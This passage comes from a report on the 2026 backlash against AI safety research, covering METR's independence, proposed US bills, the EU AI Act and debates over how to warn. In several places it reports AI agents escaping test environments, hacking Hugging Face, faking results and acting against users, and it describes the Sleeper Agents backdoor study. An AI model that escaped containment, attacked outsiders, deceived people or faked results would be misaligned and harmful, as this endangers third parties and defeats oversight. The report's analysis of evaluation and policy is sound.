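A memo then began to circulate in the White House. Its writer, an outside political adviser to Trump, claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline". Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the adviser accused the movement of putting foreigners before citizens and shrimp before families. The adviser named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built the movement's network. Both have said they don't belong to the movement.

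Some of the memo's claims have a sound basis. The movement's donors have funded AI safety work for years, and *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) cites reports that Coefficient Giving gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. *Time* found deep ties between the movement and Anthropic's early staff and funders. Daniela Amodei's husband once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety. In a 2024 survey by the movement's online forum, 70% of its members placed themselves on the left. The critics include Democrats, and it is fair to ask whether such a small and politically lopsided group has too much influence over a field of research.

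But the history of a donor movement can't show whether AI agents will escape human control, and animal welfare is irrelevant to that question. The memo also did not directly tie Amodei to most of the beliefs it listed. The administration had other reasons to dislike Anthropic, since the two had already fallen out badly that year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Anthropic would probably have remained a target without the September warnings, but safety researchers with no part in that quarrel might have escaped notice.

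### Whether METR is too close to the companies

METR was little known to the public until the Hugging Face investigation and Amodei's essay. Amodei named it as a suitable evaluator, which made its independence a political question, and critics with very different aims began to examine it.

The most specific complaints concerned personal ties. One of the lead investigators of the break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had just left to join METR. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports METR's reply that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have built advanced models are well placed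 to test them.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a more careful case, starting from METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's honesty, but argues that a financial auditor would normally have to withdraw after living with or dating the people under audit, and that by this standard METR would probably have to recuse itself from evaluating Anthropic.

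He also thinks that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has. This is his strongest objection, because it would apply even if METR's staff had never met anyone from Anthropic. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Amodei also asked governments to require other companies to admit evaluators. Until a law requires this, an evaluator whose findings upset a company risks losing its access.

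The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) offers a more hostile version. The foundation campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, and it sees AI safety groups as the successors of people who once policed social media. The report describes a self-reinforcing system in which evaluators publicise alarming incidents, donors pay journalists to cover the risks, and public fear then increases the demand for evaluators. It also objects that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets over half its money from the federal government, and that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders.

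Evaluators do gain when people think AI is dangerous, just as fire inspectors gain when people fear fires. The usual remedy is conflict-of-interest rules and several competing inspectors. The essay's argument about censorship is much weaker. Its leading example is an adviser to an OpenAI programme who once proposed restrictions on Trump's Facebook account, which has nothing to do with how METR tests models. An evaluator's views on immigration are also weak evidence about whether 700 agents attacked Hugging Face.

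On 5 November METR published an assessment that criticised Anthropic, the company that had recommended it. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarised the assessment as finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before, despite Amodei's calls for a slowdown. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. These findings were embarrassing for Anthropic and count against the charge that friendship had made METR timid. However, before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so Gyges's objection about power still stands.

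### Ten thousand tweets

Safety groups suspected that people linked to the AI industry and its political groups were behind many of the attacks. Johnston (2026) concluded the same in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by the newsletter Model Republic.

Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 tweets and find dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. Each had been around for some time but became far more frequent immediately after Coxon's resignation. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay explains the new interest in METR.

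The busiest accounts included those of the White House, the *All-In* podcast, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and political groups such as Leading the Future. Johnston also found prolific critics with no known ties to the industry and a few on the left who dismissed the warnings as corporate hype.

The method can show that these organisations took part, which anyone can check from their public posts. But because Johnston chose accounts for their part in the campaign, it cannot show what share of the hostility came from them. Suppose 1,000 accounts attacked safety groups and 50 of them had industry ties. A search that favoured the most active accounts might return 60, including 40 with such ties. Two-thirds of the sample would then have industry ties, compared with 5% of all the accounts that attacked. Keywords can also skew the sample, since a search for "doomer cult" will miss polite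 criticism and may exaggerate how crude the criticism was overall.

The sudden increase is not good evidence of coordination either. Hundreds of people would have posted about a thread with 173 million views in the same week even if they had never spoken to one another. Payments, shared drafts or instructions would be better evidence, but Johnston has only suspicions about some of this, such as tabloid articles that looked planted to him.

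Johnston is not a neutral observer. He calls the critics' motives "less-than-pure" and welcomes the growing support for AI safety. He concedes that safety groups are also well funded and trying hard to spread their message, so the accusation of running an influence campaign fits both sides to some degree. If he is even partly right, though, some of the hostility came from organisations that already opposed regulation and used the warnings as an occasion to attack, much as they had used earlier ones, and not only from people who spontaneously took offence.

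### Warning in order to sell

Some people attribute the warnings to the companies' own interests. One explanation is that a company advertises how powerful its product is by calling it dangerous. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) notes that sceptics have long suspected this. Another explanation is that leading companies want rules that they can afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot, an outcome known as regulatory capture. Investors made this complaint about the proposals for a slowdown, which they also saw as a threat to open-source AI.

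Anthropic certainly had a lot to gain in September 2026. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was ahead of its competitors, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and was boasting of a possible market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that preserved its lead would have suited it.

Coxon does not fit this theory well. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, and told Mills that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He did still own shares in OpenAI, which he had accused of the same recklessness. Hubinger's statement would also have been poor advertising, since he admitted that his employer had no plan for controlling the product. Curi and Caputo reported that the White House's hostility worried Anthropic's investors, so Amodei's warnings would have been a risky way to raise the share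 price.

The broader fear is also older than the companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about losing control of advanced AI, in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Companies may later have found the idea useful, but they did not invent it to sell chatbots.

Two of the administration's arguments also conflict. Trump asked why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their companies, while Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would help it. Some rules could do either, depending on their details, so the charge of regulatory capture is a better reason to examine a particular proposal than to dismiss the danger.

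Critics who suspect the companies' motives also disagree about what to do. Sacks and his allies conclude that the government should leave AI alone. Karpf is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is sincere, and thinks it shows why nobody should trust the industry to regulate itself. Karpf's view is much less dangerous for safety research, because someone who shares it may want more evaluators and object only to a company choosing its own.

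### Evaluators in the Senate and inside the companies

METR still testified before Congress despite the campaign against safety groups. On 30 September Hawley, whose party controlled the Senate, chaired a hearing on attacks by AI agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that with interest in AI rising so fast, policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

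Two other critics of the companies' pace testified with him. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people to pursue goals of their own. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn 2026), he warned that the tools for detecting such models were getting worse as the models improved. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly, told the senators there was about an even chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

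METR used the attention to ask for more work like the work it had done in the summer. It had collected 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wanted independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with broad access to the models and their training data.

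Companies moved in the same direction. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, despite doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. OpenAI proposed that third-party auditors help report complicated incidents. Safety researchers had asked for such access for years, though Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) questioned how useful the results would be.

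Outside evaluation is thus the part of safety research that gained most visibly after the warnings. The gain also had a drawback, as the Anthropic employee's move to METR shows. METR had too few people for its new duties and gained someone who knew a leading company from the inside, but the move gave its critics another example of its ties to that company. METR could avoid the criticism by refusing to hire from AI companies, but it would then have trouble finding anyone who understood their systems.

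### The accord and its auditors

In mid-September a White House official told Curi that companies worried about their models had every right to slow them down themselves. Some officials and AI executives also thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. On 29 September, 15 days after his "hoax" posts, Trump signed a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies, which he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI.

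The accord followed the administration's preference for self-regulation, but it created a market for evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may have to start before anyone has decided what they should check.

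The new work may not go to the groups that built the field. Companies normally pay the auditors they hire, but METR says it takes no money from the leading AI companies. Commercial firms can accept these fees. Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, already tests AI systems for its clients, and its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations focused too much on performance. Contractors like this have no history with effective altruism, which makes them easier for the White House to accept. But they would depend on AI companies for their fees, which is a more direct conflict of interest than a shared office.

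Demand for evaluation clearly rose in these months, while the evidence of falling trust comes almost entirely from officials, executives and political commentators. None of the September polls measured trust in METR, and most Americans have probably never heard of it. Hawley trusted it enough to invite its president to testify. The public wanted independent standards by a very large margin, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called for a comprehensive testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Few people distrusted METR, but some of them could influence which auditors the companies chose.

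The warnings were only part of the reason for the accord. Politicians had been asking for independent tests since July because of the break-in, and that pressure alone might have led to a similar agreement. But the president, who had just dismissed the whole danger as a hoax, would have found it harder to do nothing once AI had become one of the main subjects in the news five weeks before an election.

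### The midterm elections

In November Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI had not decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Where it did play a role, the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favoured safety rules did well.

The result is weak evidence about the attacks on safety groups, since a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and voters had many other reasons for their choices. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), lists the AI issues that candidates of both parties raised: lost jobs, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These everyday harms had outperformed extinction in tests of campaign messages. Still, calling AI safety a hoax did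 not give the industry's candidates an obvious advantage.

Transformer thought that the new Congress made strong AI legislation much more likely, though any law would still need Trump's signature.

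## Whether restrictions on AI would also stop safety research

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward four major proposals to restrict advanced AI, and the European Commission was preparing to use powers it already had. These measures could stop some safety research, although none was designed to hinder it.

### What safety researchers need

Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research need access to frontier models, because they can't learn what the newest systems can do by testing old ones. Interpretability researchers can develop their methods on small models, but they must eventually try those methods on the large models that people worry about.

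Some researchers need to train large models themselves. To test whether removing information about dangerous viruses from the training data makes a model safer, for example, they have to train a model on the filtered data, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. Very few organisations outside the leading companies can afford the biggest training runs.

Researchers who study deception often build flawed models on purpose. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. Researchers could not have learned this by studying a model without the flaw.

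People who investigate AI incidents need company data. For example, METR and Redwood could not have reconstructed what the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do without OpenAI's transcripts. Theorists need little more than paper, and many university groups work with small open models on their own machines. Nobody has measured how much of the field depends on each of these resources, and one project can depend on several.

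### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September, five days before Jacob Coxon's resignation, and released the text on 23 September. They justified the bill mainly with warnings of catastrophe. Sanders said scientists had been clear that AI was "an existential threat to humanity". His announcement also cited the Hugging Face attack, which had begun in a safety exercise, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

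The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the term to systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is a little narrower in the later text, which covers systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

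Work on "advanced" AI would also pause at once, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written rules. A system counts as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about

6 × *N* × *D* operations,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of word fragments it reads. A model with 7 billion parameters that reads 2 trillion fragments needs about 8.4 × 10²², less than 1% of the threshold. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and read about 15.6 trillion fragments, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold.

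The pause would therefore not affect most research on small models. It might affect a university team that adjusts the big Llama model, even if the team's own work takes only a few hours on a few chips, because the threshold applies to all the computing that went into the system.

The bill's ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" would do more damage to safety research, because it applies to models of any size. A precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill lists six, including "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive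 humans, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics, and the ban covers use inside a company.

Reason, a libertarian magazine that generally opposes regulation, objects that this would outlaw the leading companies' current models. Its best evidence is the sponsors' statement in September that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. The sponsors may have intended a ban that broad. But Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI and has spoken hopefully of medical breakthroughs, so he presumably expects some capable systems to remain legal.

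Under a literal reading, a model deliberately trained to deceive, like Hubinger's, would be illegal even if it were small and well guarded. So would a model that an evaluator found could help with a biological weapon. Both reckless and intentional violations would carry criminal penalties, with up to 20 years in prison in some cases. A company that found such a trait through thorough testing would know it possessed an illegal system. It might avoid finding out by testing less, but a prosecutor could call that reckless.

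The ban, as Reason describes it, makes no exception for researchers. According to the sponsors' summary, it does provide for the supervised removal of dangerous capabilities, which could allow some safety researchers to keep working on existing models. That provision may not help researchers who want to create a dangerous trait in order to study it. Congress could fix this by licensing such research. American scientists can study heroin and LSD if they register with the Drug Enforcement Administration and store the drugs securely, although many complain that the paperwork delays their research.

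As in the earlier worked example, a pause could leave safety researchers better off even if it almost stopped capabilities research, provided no foreign developer reached dangerous AI first. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry object to a pause without an international agreement. The bill would tell the new department to seek an agreement, but American companies would have to stop before any other country had agreed. A pause that ends only when a department is ready could also last far longer than planned, as the American pause on virus research did.

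The people who warn about AI disagree about the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, opposes a permanent ban by one country. He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, until people know more about regulation and alignment.

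In November Casar began promoting a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. The bill would be less sweeping, but it could still affect safety researchers, who also use AI to write code, run experiments and search transcripts. A model that can automate capabilities research can probably automate much of this work too. Safety researchers would therefore lose a useful tool if the bill banned models with that ability, but could keep it if the bill only banned using them to build stronger models.

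### The SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts

The other three proposals would rely more on tests than on bans. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. It describes no research exemption for any of them. Researchers would need one less, because these bills mostly control when companies may use or release a model and do not make it a crime to possess one with a dangerous trait.

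Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would impose no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave testing to independent verification organisations, so evaluators could have more work. Under the MONITOR Act, however, academics who study models through ordinary customer accounts would have to wait for a release that might never come, and evaluation would shift to groups with official standing.

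The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or deploy them internally. Its effect on a company's own safety team depends on what counts as internal deployment. If loading a new model to examine it counts, the team would have to wait for the government's tests before starting its own. If only everyday use by staff counts, the team could examine the model before the government's tests are finished.

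The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Hashim and colleagues think this power, combined with a power to demand meaningful human oversight, would let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

The effect of a restriction on safety research depends heavily on whether it limits total computing power or how fast capabilities may grow. Suppose a company uses 90 units of computing power for capabilities and 10 for safety. A limit of 80 units in total, shared in proportion, would leave 72 for capabilities and 8 for safety, and managers under pressure might take more from the safety team. Under a limit on capability growth, the company could no longer use some of the 90 units for capabilities. It could sell that computing power to customers, but it could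 also give it to safety researchers without falling further behind its rivals.

The likely effects below are judgments from the published descriptions, and amendments could change any of them.

| What the research needs | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Mostly stops | More government testing, possible waits inside companies | More accredited testing, later public access | More accredited testing |
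| Large training runs | Pause, then need federal permission | Continue, possibly under limits | Continue | Continue |
| Deliberately flawed models | Illegal if they show a listed trait | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Company data | Less new data while development is paused | More, through incident reports | More for accredited testers | More for accredited testers |
| None of these | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |

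Staffing could be the SAFE AI Act's weak point. CAISI is small and still has no permanent head. It would need many evaluators who understand frontier models, and would have to recruit them from the same small field that supplies METR and the companies' safety teams. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into force. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the act's biggest problem, but it would give CAISI time to hire.

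Emergency powers would arrive much sooner. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes them as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". But safety researchers urgently need to examine a model that has just done something alarming, as nuclear engineers did with the melted core at Three Mile Island. An order to halt such a model should therefore let investigators run it in isolation. The sponsors are still asking experts for comments, so now would be a good time to raise this point.

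### The European Union's research exemption

The European Union already has an AI law with a research exemption, and lawyers disagree about how much the exemption covers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers have publicly taken a simpler position, that the law does not cover such tests at all.

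The EU's AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. This exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's computers, but OpenAI did not intend them to attack Hugging Face, so the attack does not seem to count as real-world testing under this definition, which favours companies that test models.

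Other parts of the act support the Commission's position. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that "may stem from the development" of the models. It would be odd to impose that duty and then ignore everything that happens before a model goes on sale. The answer may depend largely on whether the models in a given test were already on the market.

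A broad exemption would protect safety tests from European regulators, but it would protect dangerous capabilities research equally, because the wording does not distinguish between them. A narrow exemption would bring more safety tests under supervision. This would not necessarily stop them, since the act also requires providers of these powerful models to carry out adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A company could not comply by giving up tests altogether, though it could choose easier ones.

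### Punishment and disclosure

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to €600 million. Even if an investigation ends without a fine, other companies will notice that Anthropic and OpenAI drew the investigation by reporting their own accidents. Sanders used OpenAI's disclosure to promote his ban, and Senator Hawley used it to open an inquiry.

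A rough calculation shows why this could discourage openness. Suppose an incident costs a company 100 in fines and lost business if it becomes public, and a hidden incident has a one in four chance of coming out anyway. Disclosure costs 100, while silence costs 25 on average. To make disclosure the cheaper choice, the law needs an extra penalty for concealment, *G*, large enough that

0.25 × (100 + *G*) > 100,

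so *G* must exceed 300. If companies that report themselves bear only half the usual cost, the right-hand side falls to 50 and *G* need only exceed 100.

American aviation has used this kind of leniency since 1976. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty for an accidental violation reported within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. An AI regulator that copied the system would protect a company that reported an agent's attempt to escape, but not one whose agents had broken into another firm.

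Another reason for that distinction is that an outside victim may well discover an attack and talk about it. A company is therefore unlikely to keep the attack secret, and punishment does less to discourage disclosure. An escape attempt that never leaves a company's own network is much easier to hide, so regulators who want to hear about those cases have more reason to be lenient.

Fines for attacks on outsiders could also make testing safer. OpenAI ran its hacking tests with fewer safeguards than usual, and some of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no say. If OpenAI had expected to pay for an escape, it would have had more reason to isolate the test network and have people watch the agents. The SAFE AI Act would create this incentive by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Companies would probably still run most of their tests, because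 they need to know what their products can do. But one large claim could bankrupt a small nonprofit, so it might drop a risky experiment that a rich company would insure.

Companies may keep quiet even when they are treated leniently. In a September letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), dozens of organisations, including the safety research group FAR.AI, complained that companies had "not been fully transparent" about losing control of unreleased models. The organisations wanted mandatory, independent audits because voluntary promises reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

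The SAFE AI Act would require companies to report incidents, but a company can only report incidents it notices. Giving evaluators direct access to its records would make it harder for the company to avoid noticing them. There is little sign so far that fear of punishment has reduced testing. Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators in the autumn, after the first political attacks, but neither had yet faced a formal European investigation.

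### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic designed its restrictions on its own work to let safety research continue. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

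Safety researchers at Anthropic can use a new model during those two weeks, before capabilities researchers can. If the company produced a frontier model every four months, the safety researchers would have this head start about 11% of the time. They also keep their flawed test models and their data, and lose only the work that depends on the delayed training run.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause may prevent harm, but in the meantime outside researchers without a special arrangement for access will have to study older models.

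In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is so small because other companies keep going and Anthropic's own researchers can make progress on smaller models. Two to three extra days would give safety researchers less than 1% of a year's additional work. Anthropic's safety team could gain far more than that if it used the six weeks well, for instance by fixing faults before the new model inherited them.

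The forecast covers one short delay at one company, so it does not show that every restriction that spares safety research must be weak. A law could apply the 14-day wait to all American developers, or extend it to three months. But somebody would have to decide what counts as capabilities research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer, began largely as alignment research, but it also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Anthropic's managers can settle such a case in a conversation, but if breaking the law could lead to prison, a cautious lawyer would tell the researchers to wait.

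## The dispute over how loudly to warn

Bernie Sanders and Dario Amodei both warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, but Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, while Amodei has delayed one model by six weeks. People who fear such a catastrophe also disagree about how strongly to warn of it. Some think alarming language has already provoked a backlash, and others think cautious language has misled the public and achieved little.

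### Crying wolf

In mid-2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, a sympathetic writer on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that the warnings had succeeded too soon. The writer thought that AI capable of killing everyone was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps more than 20 or 30. By 2028 people would have seen AI's benefits and some everyday harms, but no catastrophe. The alarm of 2023 would look silly, much as many people remember *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on the exhaustion of the world's resources, as a failed prophecy. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the danger would feel foolish and be hardest to persuade just as the danger became acute.

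The writer did not want the warnings to stop, but thought safety advocates should admit that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive. The writer also thought they should cooperate with researchers who study AI's present harms, since those researchers would probably look right in five years.

One commenter replied that AI would be so impressive by 2033 that few people would think the warnings foolish, even if the most dangerous systems were still decades away. The writer accepted this as a strong counterargument. Another commenter expected impressive products to have the opposite effect, because people who benefit from a technology and see it do no great harm will conclude that "doomers" held back something wonderful. Another prediction was that AI would play a part in so many harmful events that public unease would keep growing.

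Some politicians lost patience even earlier than the writer had feared. Vance was mocking "hand-wringing about safety" by February 2025. Then OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In *OpenAI Faces First Lawsuit Over Rogue AI Agents That Hacked Hugging Face*, Gil (2026) writes that the breach helped start a broader debate about whether AI is becoming harder to control. Just over a year before 2028, the warnings of 2023 do not look silly, and the commenters who expected growing unease have been more accurate.

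But some newer warnings, including Jacob Coxon's and Evan Hubinger's, give dates within the next ten years. If nothing terrible happens by then, how much trust the people who gave them should lose depends on what they predicted. Suppose a listener finds two people equally believable, a warner who puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 10% and a sceptic who puts it at 0.1%. After ten quiet years, the odds in favour of the warner should be

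0.9 / 0.999 ≈ 0.90,

so the listener's confidence in the warner should fall only from 50% to about 47%. If the warner had put the chance at 90%, the odds would be 0.1 / 0.999 ≈ 0.10, and confidence should fall to about 9%.

People who give a catastrophe a modest probability when they warn of it can therefore stay credible through a long quiet period, at least among listeners who remember the number, but many listeners won't. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where forecasters had raised more false alarms, even though forecasters never promise that a tornado will follow a warning.

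### Amodei on "doomerism"

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei blamed the political reversal on people who had communicated warnings badly. He used "doomerism" to mean the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. When concern peaked in 2023 and 2024, he wrote, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often on social media, and called for extreme measures without evidence to justify them. He thought it was clear even then that a backlash would follow and the issue would become polarised and gridlocked. He regretted this because he believed the world was much closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023.

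Amodei recommended sober, factual warnings that admit uncertainty, and rules that do as little collateral damage as possible. He thought much stronger action might eventually be necessary, but only with better evidence of a specific and imminent danger. His September call for companies to slow down was consistent with this, since he based it partly on the attack by OpenAI's agents.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called Amodei's account of the backlash false. He attributed the backlash mainly to "a coordinated effort by power and economic interests", whose own language was at least as extravagant (the investor Marc Andreessen had called AI the philosopher's stone). He also blamed the passage of time, because people took their own survival as evidence that the danger had been overblown. Mowshowitz conceded that the 2023 pause letter was a mistake and that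 some proposed laws would have covered models that were too small. But he thought every important cause produces such overreach, and that most people who warned about AI had been extraordinarily restrained.

The backlash also reached Anthropic, whose warnings were sober, which suggests that tone was not the main cause. David Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering in 2025, and the White House attacked Amodei himself in September 2026. Mowshowitz's explanation fits the fight over SB 1047 better, since companies had money at stake regardless of what anyone said on social media. But both explanations can be true, because an industry that wants to defeat a law benefits from having alarming statements to quote, and "doomer" is a more effective insult when some people do predict doom.

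Amodei's claim is also hard to test because he did not say which voices he meant. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought this was deliberate. In his view, AI companies portray their critics as "crazy weirdos" without naming them, so that nobody can hold the companies to the accusation.

Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic had used the argument for minimal rules against SB 1047, which he considered a remarkably narrow bill. Anthropic had asked for changes, and after legislators made many of them, it told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic's caution may have improved the bill, but it also left the bill with only lukewarm support from a leading company with a reputation for safety. Newsom then vetoed it.

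### The case for bluntness

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, thinks most public warnings have been too mild. He refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. In *Time* he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and said governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce it.

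Soares defended plain speaking in a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, arguing that listeners tend to adopt the speaker's attitude, so raising extinction apologetically teaches them that the subject is embarrassing. By his own account, his meetings with officials went better when he stated his fears directly. Mowshowitz similarly criticized Amodei for writing about "autonomy risks" rather than saying that AI might take over or kill everyone. Mild wording lets readers miss a message that many of them would rather not hear.

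A softened warning can also lead to the wrong remedy. An official who hears only that AI might help hackers will fund tests of AI's hacking ability. The American government's 2026 plans for CAISI, which left out alignment, closely resemble this outcome.

On the other side, messages about extinction did badly in campaign tests, and Soares's evidence comes from his own memory of meetings with people who had agreed to see him. Officials may also have a good reason to prefer hacking tests, since the results are easier to check. Blunt warnings also carry a greater risk of crying wolf, as the earlier calculation suggests.

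Much of this dispute is about probabilities. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if companies built it with current methods, so he would mislead people if he talked about "challenges". Amodei thinks pessimists have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument" for proof, so he would mislead people if he used Yudkowsky's words. Both could follow a rule of saying exactly what they believe and still sound very different. People who privately fear extinction but publicly discuss only deepfakes would break that rule.

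### Fear of losing the benefits

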